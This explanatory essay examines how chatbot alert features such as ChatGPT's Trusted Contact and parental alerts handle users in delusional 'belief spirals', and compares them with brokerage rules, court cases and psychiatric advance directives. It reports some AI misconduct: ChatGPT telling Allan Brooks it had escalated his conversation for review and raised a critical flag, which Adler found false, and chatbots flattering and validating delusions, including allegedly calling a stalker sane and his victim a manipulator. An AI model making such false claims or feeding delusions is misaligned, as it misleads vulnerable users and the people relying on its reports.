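Relatives have to judge a spiral by the user's sleep, money and mood, while the chatbot company has the whole conversation but usually tells nobody about it. Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026, is a limited exception. An adult user names someone in advance, and OpenAI may alert that person if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. This is a form of advance consent, in which people give permission while well for others to be told, or to act, if they later become unwell. The feature would probably miss most belief spirals because OpenAI did not build it to detect them.

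### From nomination to alert

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user nominates one adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, the user can ask someone else. The contact does not need a ChatGPT account.

The alert process starts only when OpenAI's automated systems flag a conversation as a possible serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach the contact first. The user gets this notice before any reviewer sees the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation without this notice does not go to human review and cannot lead to an alert.

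A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and OpenAI says it aims to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. At launch, the message said the user "may be going through a difficult time" and asked the contact to check in, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. The contact could open further details, which said the user had discussed suicide. OpenAI does not share any of the conversation itself.

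OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to start gently, with a line such as "You have not seemed like yourself lately", and to ask plainly about suicide if they are worried. It suggests trying another trusted person if they can't reach the user, and tells them that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe.

Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement. The user can remove the contact in the settings at any time. A contact who has already accepted has to write to OpenAI Support, and removal may take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

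### Where the chain breaks for a belief spiral

The biggest obstacle is that talk of suicide or self-harm triggers the alert, and a man who tells ChatGPT that he has broken modern encryption, or that his mother is spying on him, has mentioned neither. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in only about one message in 5,700. One such message might be enough to cause an alert, so the share of spirals that cause one could be much higher, but a spiral can run for thousands of messages first. The alert might come only after the belief had collapsed or ended the user's marriage, long after the weeks when a friend's doubts would have mattered most.

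OpenAI's description of what triggers an alert seems to have narrowed since May. The launch announcement referred to users who may have discussed harming themselves, but by August the help page referred only to suicide. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late November, describes Trusted Contact in the same way. The wording may have changed without any change in practice, but the trigger does not appear to have widened.

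The user also has to choose the contact well, and each account can have only one. Allan Brooks might reasonably have picked his best friend, Louis, who also got caught up in the discovery. His brother would have been a better choice, but Brooks could hardly have known that beforehand. Someone who enrols after a spiral has begun could nominate a fellow believer.

A user who stops trusting the contact can remove them. The contact may find out, because OpenAI's guidance addresses people who have received a removal notice. For a sister already uneasy about her brother, that notice could be a more useful warning than any alert the feature is designed to send. But the notice is ambiguous, because OpenAI also removes contacts who turn out to be ineligible.

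The notice users receive before human review is fair to them, and it may prompt some to call a friend themselves. But someone who already believes a company is watching them could take the notice as proof. They might also remove the trusted contact before the reviewers finish, and it is unclear whether that would stop the alert.

The feature works only on personal accounts, so it does not cover the workspaces that employers and universities provide. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the feature did not work with ChatGPT's voice mode, though OpenAI said it was working on this. Chad Nicholls, who talked to ChatGPT through a headset, might therefore have had little protection. A user can also leave the feature's coverage by opening a second account or switching to another chatbot.

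Human review takes staff, and OpenAI may not have enough. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. A different team may handle Trusted Contact, and OpenAI has not published actual review times for that feature.

Even an alert that arrives quickly does not include any information about a delusion. Suppose a woman learns from an alert that her brother has mentioned suicide. She calls to ask about it, and he says he has never felt better and is about to change physics. OpenAI's guidance for contacts has no advice on false beliefs, so she might hang up relieved.

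### Who has signed up

OpenAI has not published how many people have enrolled, how many alerts it has sent or what happened afterwards. A spokesperson told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

NPR's checks suggest that many users have never heard of the feature. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen it mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked about it in a voice conversation, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature depends on planning ahead, but OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress, which is late to be doing so.

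Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people who had been suicidal asked for a contact they could set up while they were thinking clearly. But these participants already knew what a crisis was like, and someone who has never had a delusion doesn't have that reason to prepare for one.

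An example with invented numbers shows how much enrolment matters. Suppose that of 1,000 people in a belief spiral, 100 have a trusted contact, and a fifth of those 100 say something about suicide to ChatGPT. If OpenAI's systems and reviewers catch three-quarters of these cases, 15 contacts get an alert. Perfect detection would raise the number of alerts to only 20. Raising enrolment from 10% to 50% would raise it to 75, as would keeping enrolment at 10% and extending the trigger to cover every spiral. Unlike higher enrolment, though, the wider trigger could bring many more false alarms, because spirals are so rare.

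### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of an alert for parents that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. In the original version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, reviewers looked at signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm, and the company contacted the parents if the reviewers found acute distress.

Unlike the adult feature, parental alerts have expanded. By late November 2026, reviewers could also alert a parent to behaviour associated with disordered eating. OpenAI could also notify parents that it had permanently closed a teenager's account over conversations about violence. It was gradually adding notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account because of a serious concern about violence.

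The alert about eating is a precedent for alerts about spirals. It shows that OpenAI will tell a parent about something other than suicide, and disordered eating, like a spiral, can go on for months without an obvious emergency. OpenAI also has a way to detect possible psychosis and mania, which it used for its 2025 estimate, but it has not used it to alert parents. The parents of the 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's case report would probably have received no alert about her conversations on past lives and supernatural powers.

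A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and alerts are then on by default. The parent cannot read the chats. Either can unlink the accounts, but ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager does. The link ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older, which is when one of the peak periods for a first psychotic episode begins. After that, the parent can get alerts only if the user chooses the parent as a trusted contact.

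#### An outside test

The only detailed outside test of these alerts found that they often failed to arrive. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers at Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, created more than a dozen new teenage accounts in 2026 and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but none produced an alert.

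OpenAI replied that alerts can work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the test accounts had not been linked that long, so the lack of alerts from them shows only that newly linked accounts are unprotected. Other accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no alerts. Common Sense Media did not say how many accounts were in each group.

Accounts that the testers used for weeks did a little better. On one, they sent 990 prompts before OpenAI launched its new teenage version of ChatGPT in August. Child psychiatrists had judged that 541 of those prompts called for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. On another account, used after the launch, 251 of 450 prompts called for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived again, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Parents don't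 need a separate alert for each of these 792 prompts, so comparing that number with the four alerts would be unfair. But neither of the later alerts showed when the conversation had taken place, which makes it hard for a parent to know how urgent it is.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious any one message is. This is plausible but uncertain, because only two accounts produced alerts and reviewers might have recognised some of the short conversations as tests. If history does matter, alerts could help detect a danger that builds slowly, as a spiral does, but a user who opened a new account would have no history on it.

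The test covered teenagers' accounts, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of Trusted Contact, the feature for adults. Both features use much the same sequence of automated flag, human review and short message, so the results are a reason for caution about both. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists what outsiders could not find out in August, including how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system failed to send one.

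### What other companies offer

Meta's alerts are the most similar to OpenAI's. In July 2026, Meta announced alerts for parents whose teenagers discuss suicide or self-harm with its chatbot, Meta AI (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). The alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, according to Hill's *Meta AI Expands Safety Provisions To Alert Parents If Teens Discuss Suicide* (2026). Mangalam's *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm* (2026) reports that Meta was also adding human review. By late October, its self-harm alerts to parents covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026).

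Google seems to be building something similar for Gemini. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found unreleased text in Google's Android app on 6 November. The text would tell a child that a parent "will be notified if Gemini detects chats related to hurting yourself". At that point Gemini could not report chats to parents, and companies sometimes drop features they have started to build. Schenck and AssembleDebug wonder whether the warning might discourage teenagers from mentioning their troubles at all.

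Character.AI has relied more on limiting access. In March 2025 it introduced a weekly email that shows parents how long their teenager spent on the service and which characters they talked to. Later that year it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Anthropic has restricted Claude to adults and does not appear to offer alerts to friends or relatives.

| Service | Trigger | Recipient | Consent | Human review | Content disclosed |
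|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Trusted Contact | Possible serious risk of suicide | One adult whom the user chose | User enrols and contact accepts | Yes | That suicide came up; no chats |
| ChatGPT, parental alerts | Self-harm, disordered eating, some cases involving violence | Linked parent or guardian | Both agree to link accounts | Yes for self-harm and eating; may differ for violence | Type of concern and any action on the account; no chats |
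| Meta AI | Teenager discusses suicide or self-harm | Parent using supervision tools | Depends on supervision being set up | Yes | That suicide or self-harm came up |
| Gemini (unreleased) | Self-harm | Parent | Child sees a notice that alerts are on | Not known | Not known |
| Character.AI, weekly email | None; it reports routine activity | Parent | Teenager enters the parent's address | No | Time spent and characters used; no chats |
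| Claude | No alert found | – | – | – | – |

Unlike the alerts, the Character.AI email does not depend on a crisis, which is an advantage in detecting a belief spiral. A mother who saw that her son's use had risen from one hour a day to nine would have reason to ask him about it, without software having to judge whether he was deluded. None of the companies appears to send such a report to an adult's friend or partner, even at the adult's request.

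### When a relative contacts the company

A relative can try to report a user, but none of the five companies appears to have a procedure meant for worried families. OpenAI accepts reports of content that may break the law or its terms, either through a web form or through the thumbs-down button under a ChatGPT message, where the user can select "Safety or Legal concern". A husband cannot press that button without access to his wife's account, and a sincere belief that a spirit is speaking through ChatGPT does not break the law or OpenAI's terms.

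Threats are more likely to get a response. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company acts when it detects that someone may be using its tools to plan violence. But a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026 alleges that even a detailed report of abuse produced no result.

The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says her former boyfriend began using ChatGPT to talk through their breakup in 2024. By about August 2025 he believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that a powerful cabal was after him. ChatGPT allegedly told him he was a "level ten in sanity" and described Doe as a manipulator. He used it to produce dozens of false psychological reports about her, sent them to her family, friends and colleagues, and later threatened violence.

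Doe sent OpenAI evidence in November 2025, according to Dupré's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*. The company reportedly called the abuse "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to look into it, but Doe says it never followed up. OpenAI's systems had already flagged the man's account over "mass casualty weapons" and suspended it. An employee then restored it, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, which also reports that the company allegedly had at least three warnings about him.

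Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he was later released because of a procedural error. OpenAI suspended his accounts after Doe sued. A judge then ordered the company to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported.

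Most of this account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and a single case cannot show how OpenAI treats other reports. But Doe had documents, threats and a named user, which is far more than most relatives have. A brother who can say only that his sister is awake all night talking about a mission should probably expect less from OpenAI. He should call a doctor, or the police if there are threats, without waiting for the company to answer.

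He should not ask the chatbot to pass on the report either. When Brooks's spiral ended, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it immediately. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for internal review, and when he questioned this, it said his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Adler found that these claims were false.

### The broker's trusted contact

American brokerage firms have used trusted contacts since 2018, mainly to protect older clients from fraud. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the firms, governs the practice through two rules.

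Rule 4512 requires a firm to make a reasonable effort to get the name and details of a trusted adult when a client opens a personal account, and again when it updates the account's records. The client can decline and still open the account. The firm must explain in writing that it may contact this person and disclose information about the account to address possible financial exploitation. It may also call to check the client's contact details or health, or to find out whether the client has a legal guardian or someone with power of attorney. If a client names her daughter, a broker who notices that the client has become confused can call the daughter before any money goes missing. Being a trusted contact does not by itself allow the daughter to trade or withdraw money.

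Rule 2165 lets the firm delay a payment or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the client. It covers clients aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose mental or physical impairment prevents them from protecting their own interests. The first hold can last up to 15 business days. The firm can extend it to a total of 55 business days if its review supports the suspicion and it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court. It must tell the trusted contact about the hold within two business days, unless it cannot reach that person or suspects them of the exploitation. If the client's capacity is declining but the firm doesn't suspect exploitation, it may have reason to call the trusted contact, but it cannot place a hold.

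A chatbot company could copy several parts of the brokerage system. Brokerage firms have to ask every client for a trusted contact, whereas ChatGPT users have to find the setting themselves. A broker can call the contact about concerns that aren't emergencies and give some specifics about what prompted the call. The brokerage system also makes an exception when the contact is under suspicion. Trusted Contact leaves it to users to deal with the risk that they may have chosen the wrong person.

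Brokers have an easier job in other ways. They can compare an odd withdrawal with years of ordinary ones, and a client who is being defrauded will usually be glad later that somebody stopped it. They also have far fewer clients than ChatGPT has users. But the rules might not stop someone from spending their savings because of a spiral. Nobody was exploiting Joe Alary in the ordinary sense when he bought equipment for his AI companion. If he had sold investments to pay for it, a worried broker might have had grounds to call his trusted contact but probably not to hold the money.

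Good evidence on how well the brokerage system works is hard to find. At least some firms use the permitted holds, since FINRA lengthened them in 2022 after firms said in a review that investigations often needed more time. But there do not seem to be reliable public figures on how many clients name a contact when asked, or how often a call to that contact prevents a loss. Even a firm with careful records would struggle to measure prevented losses, because it cannot know what the client would have done without the call.

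## Privacy, autonomy and who should be told

A man in a belief spiral may see a call to his sister as a betrayal because he wants to keep his belief. This differs from a broker's call to a client's daughter, which protects money the client usually wants to keep. Whether someone should call the sister anyway depends largely on how sound the man's judgement still is, and on who gets to decide that.

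### The case for telling someone

Adults normally decide for themselves who hears about their health. The main argument for an exception is that a spiral can damage the judgement a person would use to decide. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that relatives and clinicians have linked chatbots' validation to people failing to seek help. The researchers want clinicians to involve families in safety planning, and companies to build quick routes from the chatbot to human support.

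The harm can be severe and can fall on other people, as it did on Suzanne Adams. Helplines leave the user to decide whether to seek help, which may not be enough. Many of the 19 users whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had repeated crises while messaging a chatbot, and the researchers suggest that giving such users a phone number may not work.

A friend might do the most good in the first week, but the case for overriding the user's wishes is weaker then, because the user may still have some insight and the alarm is more likely to be false. By the fifth week that case is much stronger, but the friend can probably do less.

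### Someone has to read the conversation

An alert based on what a user writes requires software to scan the conversation, and with Trusted Contact a person may read it too. The digital-rights group EFF calls chat logs "tempting targets for law enforcement" and wants companies to insist on a warrant before handing them over. Users seem to share the worry. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger when OpenAI disclosed that its reviewers could report threats against others to the police. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) that lawyers would probably debate when companies need to share such data with the police.

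Detecting spirals would involve more guesswork than detecting talk of suicide, because the software would have to infer from someone's remarks about physics or God that they might be deluded. Hanson points out in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that privacy laws in Washington state and Connecticut protect inferences about a user's mental state as health data.

Companies already scan conversations for abuse, so giving up alerts would not make the chats private. But each new purpose gives a company a reason to keep more data and show it to more staff. A better argument for alerts is that some useful warnings, such as the report of hours that Character.AI sends to parents, don't require anyone to read the conversations. However, counting hours would also flag many programmers who use chatbots heavily for work.

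### Users may stop confiding

Futurism points out that users may share delusional or dangerous ideas with ChatGPT because they don't want anyone they know to hear them. NDTV warns that users may stop being honest if the chatbot could alert a parent or spouse. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, says that uncertainty about confidentiality leads users to censor themselves.

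According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend, and she later died by suicide. An alert might have reached someone who could help her, but if she had known that an alert was possible, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

The best reply to the concern that alerts make users hold back is that an optional alert affects only people who choose it. If users hold back because they are unsure who will be told what, a clear rule should also help. Nobody appears to have measured how many users hold back because of alerts.

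A user's silence may also do less harm in a belief spiral than in a suicidal crisis, because someone who stops telling a flattering chatbot about a cosmic mission loses a source of agreement as well as a confidant. The danger is that they will start discussing the mission with a chatbot that has no alerts and behaves worse.

### The contact may be the danger

A controlling husband could insist that his wife name him as her contact, then use an alert as an excuse to take her phone or tell a court she is unstable. Even a freely chosen contact can be a poor choice. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that a chatbot cannot reproduce how a trained clinician helps a patient decide whom to choose.

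OpenAI lets the user choose who is told and doesn't share the chats with that person. This protects users who can choose freely but does little for someone whose partner watches the screen. A company could do more by letting users name a professional instead of a relative and replace a contact without telling that person. But a trustworthy relative who was removed without being told would miss a warning that could be useful, so no setting suits both kinds of user.

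### A young person's sexuality or faith

A gay teenager may be suicidal because his home is hostile. An alert to his parents would not include his messages, but they would probably ask what was wrong and might search his phone. Something similar has already happened with software that schools use to monitor pupils. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US privacy group, some students said that such software had led to someone's sexuality or gender identity being revealed without their consent.

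In China, AI companion services must let parents see summaries of how their child uses them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A summary could easily reveal that a daughter had been asking about girls, or about leaving her parents' religion.

Supporters of parental alerts can point out that children have less right than adults to hide a danger to their lives from their parents, and that OpenAI links the accounts only if the teenager agrees. But a teenager who depends on his parents may not feel free to refuse. Letting him name an aunt or a school counsellor to receive the alerts would keep most of the benefit while reducing the risk.

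### An unusual belief is not an illness

Many healthy people believe in spirits or conspiracies, or think they are unrecognized geniuses. Nimesh Desai, an Indian psychiatrist quoted by NDTV, doubts that algorithms can capture the "finer nuances" of unusual thinking. Chatbots can misread much simpler cases. In one test Hanson describes, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the chatbot mistook this for a philosophical question.

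Disability advocates object more broadly that a judgement about someone's mind often becomes a reason to take away their choices. In 2014 the United Nations committee on disability rights said that governments should not deny people the right to make their own decisions because of an assessment of their mental capacity. Many governments and psychiatrists disagree, because a person in acute psychosis may refuse treatment they would later be glad to have had.

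An alert restricts a person's freedom far less than a hospital order does, but a message saying that someone "may be delusional" could harm them for years, particularly in a custody dispute. A message that describes lost sleep or long hours with an AI would give a friend enough reason to visit and leave the belief for the two of them to discuss.

### Katz v. Superior Court

American courts faced a similar question in the 1970s, when parents sought legal control over adult children who had joined new religions. The best-known ruling is the California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977). That March, a San Francisco judge had made the parents of five Unification Church members, aged 21 to 26 according to Christianity Today, their temporary conservators, a kind of legal guardian. The orders let the parents decide, for about a month, where their children lived and required a parent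 to be with them at all times. The parents wanted to use the time to deprogram them.

Much of the parents' evidence would sound familiar to a family living with a spiral. They signed identical declarations describing abrupt personality changes, money going to the group's leaders, and apparent mind control. Barbara Underwood's father said that his daughter had once been curious about all kinds of ideas but had become childlike and cared about little except the church, though he agreed that she looked healthy. She raised money for the church for many hours a day without pay.

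The parents' psychiatrist interviewed the five for a little over an hour and reported blunted emotions, poor memory and short attention spans. He blamed "coercive persuasion", or brainwashing. But he testified that Underwood was not psychotic and had no standard psychiatric diagnosis. A psychiatrist for the members said these experiences usually accompany religious devotion.

The trial judge sided with the parents and partly explained why: "I could see the love here of a parent for his child".

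#### Why the appeal court disagreed

At the time, California law let a court appoint a conservator for an adult "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The appeal judges thought this wording might make sense for property, because a court can measure a financial loss. They found it too vague for beliefs, because a court has no "universal truth" against which to measure religious deception. They added that advertising exposes everyone to artful persuasion.

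The judges would have rejected the orders even if the law had been clearer. They held that California could force treatment on an adult only through its mental health law, with the protections that law provides. A harmless person also had to be "gravely disabled", which then meant unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. The judges said that anything less would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control". Nobody had shown that any of the five was gravely disabled.

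The orders also violated religious freedom, because a court would have to question the faith itself to decide whether faith or coercion had changed someone's life.

The judges said only that reasonable people could disagree about whether brainwashing was a myth. By 11 April, while the appeal was still under way, three of the five had given up their challenge and consented to their parents' control, so the ruling freed only the other two. The court did not settle whether the three had recovered once they were away from the church, as a parent might say, or whether their parents had worn them down, as a critic might. Some alleged that deprogrammers had broken the court's orders, but it dropped the matter, mainly to avoid disrupting the families again.

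#### What the ruling implies for families

*Katz* limits what a court can do to an adult. A mother can still argue with her son or call a doctor, and an alert from a chatbot company does not put anyone in custody. But the case shows how easily loving parents and a sympathetic judge can treat a change in personality as a loss of free will. Long hours, lost interests and a new sense of mission are also signs of a spiral. If a family wants a court or hospital to act, it needs to show that the person is in danger or cannot look after themselves, not just that the belief is strange.

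Some AI-induced beliefs are easier to judge than religious ones because they can be tested. A friend can check whether a man can break modern encryption, while a court has no way to check whether a spirit is speaking. Still, being wrong about encryption does not justify taking away someone's control of their life. The appeal judges quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in an earlier case that freedom requires putting up with "a good deal of rubbish".

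Some people in spirals are also much more obviously ill than the five church members were, and *Katz* leaves mental health law available for them. California widened that law in 2023 by extending grave disability to people whose mental illness or severe addiction leaves them unable to keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care. A man who hasn't slept for six nights might now qualify even if he has plenty of food at home.

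A later case suggests examining the persuader's conduct instead of the believer's beliefs. In 1988, California's Supreme Court let former members sue the Unification Church over deceptive recruiting. The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* described the ruling as distinguishing protected beliefs from unprotected conduct. By the same reasoning, a court could examine how a company trained a chatbot to flatter people without ruling on whether a user's revelation was true.

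### Consent given in advance

Psychiatric advance directives partly address the problem of people who lose insight. In these documents, someone who is well says what should happen if they become ill. They can list treatments they accept or refuse, name people the hospital should call, and often appoint someone to make decisions for them. The directive usually takes effect when clinicians find that the person has lost the capacity to decide.

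A Ulysses contract is stricter than most advance directives because it tells clinicians to follow it even if the person objects at the time. It is named after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could safely hear the Sirens' deadly song, and told them to ignore any later order to release him.

#### What studies found

People are much more likely to write a psychiatric advance directive when someone helps them. In a 2006 American trial by Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues, 469 people with severe mental illness either had a session with a trained facilitator or received only written information and a referral. Of those offered the session, 61% completed a directive, compared with 3% of the others. None of them used it to refuse all treatment, which some psychiatrists had feared. Few people may use a setting that they have to find in a menu on their own.

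Evidence on whether directives prevent crises is mixed. Claire Henderson and colleagues tested joint crisis plans, which patients draw up with their clinicians, in a 2004 English trial of 160 people. Over 15 months, 13% of those with a plan were compulsorily admitted, compared with 27% of those without one. An English trial of 569 people, led by Graham Thornicroft and published in 2013, found almost no difference, with 18% admitted in the plan group and 20% in the other. Many clinicians there had not engaged properly with the planning, so the result may reflect poor implementation more than a flaw in the idea. A 2016 meta-analysis by Mark de Jong and colleagues found about 23% fewer compulsory admissions with advance statements.

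People who have been seriously ill often favor the stricter version. In a 2021 study by Tania Gergel and colleagues, 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder endorsed directives that would bind them during an episode. Most of these supporters said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. But, like the people in Ursula Whiteside's focus groups, they were planning for something they had already been through. John Jacquez, a man with schizoaffective disorder who is suing OpenAI, told Futurism that he "never would've touched" ChatGPT if he had known it could reinforce delusions, so he could hardly have planned for that danger.

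Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that naming a trusted person in advance can make it easier to get help while preserving autonomy. His association advised OpenAI on the feature, so he is not independent. Samir Parikh, an Indian psychiatrist, is more sceptical. He told NDTV that therapists know when and how to involve someone else, and ideally always do so with consent.

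#### When the user changes their mind

Suppose a woman names her brother in January as the person to be told if she shows signs of a belief spiral. In May she comes to believe that he is jealous of her mission, so she removes him in the settings. The condition she wanted him to be told about has led her to withdraw her consent.

A hospital can deal with this by assessing her capacity. If she still has it, her new decision counts, and if she has lost it, the directive may stand. A chatbot company cannot examine her, and its software would be a poor substitute for a clinician. Privacy law may also be an obstacle. European data protection law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and Hanson notes that some new American laws, including one in Vermont, also require consent to be revocable.

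Washington state's psychiatric directive form sensibly asks people to choose, while they are well, whether they will be able to revoke the directive after losing capacity. The United Nations disability committee likewise said that people should decide for themselves when their directive starts and stops, and write this into the text.

A chatbot could ask a similar question at enrolment, letting users choose whether removing a contact takes effect at once or after a delay of, for example, seven days, with a note to the contact in the meantime. A woman who fears her partner could choose immediate removal, while a man who has been manic before could choose the delay, which might give his brother enough time to visit. Companies would need legal advice on whether the delay was lawful, and the user could still switch to another chatbot. Even so, the delay would address the withdrawal problem without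 relying on software to judge the user's mental state.

### Four designs for one user

Suppose Anna, who is 34, has named her brother as her trusted contact. She lives with a husband who reads her messages and controls her money. She comes to believe that a chatbot is passing on messages from her dead mother. By the tenth day she is talking to it 14 hours a day, sleeping three hours a night and missing work. She has never mentioned suicide. Suppose also that the company's software can recognise this pattern, though no company has shown that its software can do this reliably.

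| Design | What happens on day ten | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | Nothing | Nobody learns anything from the company | Her brother finds out when she is in hospital |
| Prompt to the user | The app suggests that she sleep and call her brother | She keeps control, and a mistaken prompt does little harm | She ignores it, or takes it as a test from her mother |
| Alert agreed in advance | Her brother hears that she has been online day and night | Someone she chose can visit | She never enrolled, or has removed him |
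| Alert without consent | The company picks someone, probably her husband | It can reach people who never enrolled | He uses it to control her |

If Anna's husband were kind, alerting him without her consent might get her help fastest, but the company could not know whether he was.

False alarms also matter. In the earlier illustration of a million users, 700 of them in spirals, two independent checks leave 448 correct flags and about 400 false ones. Without a consent requirement, alerts would go to the families of everyone flagged. If only 10% of users had agreed to alerts, and people in spirals were as likely to have agreed as anyone else, about 45 correct alerts and 40 false ones would go out. Requiring consent would miss about 400 real spirals but spare about 360 healthy people from having a relative told they might be losing touch with reality.

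A reasonable system would prompt the user first, then send an alert the user had agreed to if the pattern continued. Prompts could go to everyone the software flagged, because a false one takes only a few seconds of the user's time. Telling someone without the user's consent is much easier to justify when a life is in immediate danger, and then emergency services are usually a better choice than a spouse. To reach more of the missed 400, companies could ask every new user to name a contact, as brokers do.

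Moore and colleagues also raise the possibility of having crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation. This would give the user a trained person to talk to without involving the family. But a draft of China's companion rules included a similar idea for users who mentioned self-harm, and the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly joining a chat the user thought was private could make things worse, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Anna might welcome the stranger as another messenger, while a man who thinks the government is watching him would take the intrusion as proof.

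### What clinicians may hear and say

Doctors in both the United States and the United Kingdom can listen to a patient's family, although families often assume that confidentiality prevents any conversation. The American health privacy rule, known as HIPAA, restricts what clinicians disclose but doesn't stop them from listening. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them not to refuse to listen to a relative on grounds of confidentiality.

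| Situation | United States (HIPAA) | United Kingdom (General Medical Council guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| A relative wants to report a concern | The clinician may listen | The doctor should not refuse to listen because of confidentiality |
| The patient agrees to sharing | The clinician may share what is relevant to the relative's role in care | The doctor may share what the patient has agreed to |
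| The patient lacks capacity | The clinician may share relevant information if it is in the patient's best interests | The doctor may share relevant information if it is of overall benefit to the patient |
| The patient has capacity and objects, and only the patient is at risk | The clinician may tell someone able to help if the threat is serious and imminent | The doctor should usually respect the refusal |
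| Other people are at serious risk | The clinician may tell someone able to prevent the harm if the threat is serious and imminent | The doctor may disclose if the public interest outweighs confidentiality |

These are summaries, and American state laws can be stricter. In California, therapists may also have a duty to protect someone a patient threatens, a duty that dates to the 1976 case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. If a patient said that his mother was spying on him and that he meant to stop her, his therapist might have to protect her.

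In the table, British doctors appear less willing than American ones to override an adult who is a danger only to himself. The practical difference may be small, because English guidance on suicide prevention says that someone at imminent risk of suicide may lack capacity at that moment. Capacity is harder to judge in a person in a spiral, and clinicians can disagree about it, because he may understand his treatment options perfectly well and still be certain that he doesn't need any.

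A relative who talks to a clinician should ask what will happen to anything they say. British doctors may have to tell the patient what the relative said, particularly if it affects treatment. An American clinician who promises the relative confidentiality can withhold from the patient any parts of the record that would identify the relative. A sister whose brother is already suspicious of her should get an answer before she describes his behaviour.

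The simplest solution is for the patient to give permission in advance. Someone who has recovered from one episode can sign a form that allows the clinic to speak to a named person and lists the subjects that are off limits. The clinic can then call that person early, without having to decide whether the patient has lost decision-making capacity.

### Whether any chatbot law requires an alert

A Chinese law on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, a provider that detects a threat to a user's life must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The firm's examples are an intention to self-harm or commit suicide and a major loss of property. The service agreement must require users to supply necessary information, including a guardian or emergency contact.

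The property trigger might apply to someone who was emptying their savings to free a chatbot they believed was sentient. But a delusion alone does not appear to require a call, and the law covers only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, which excludes work assistants, educational services and tools for answering questions. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that a writing assistant can become a confidant, and the rules give no clear way to classify one that does. The penalties are also small for a large company. The highest fine that Latham & Watkins lists is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm.

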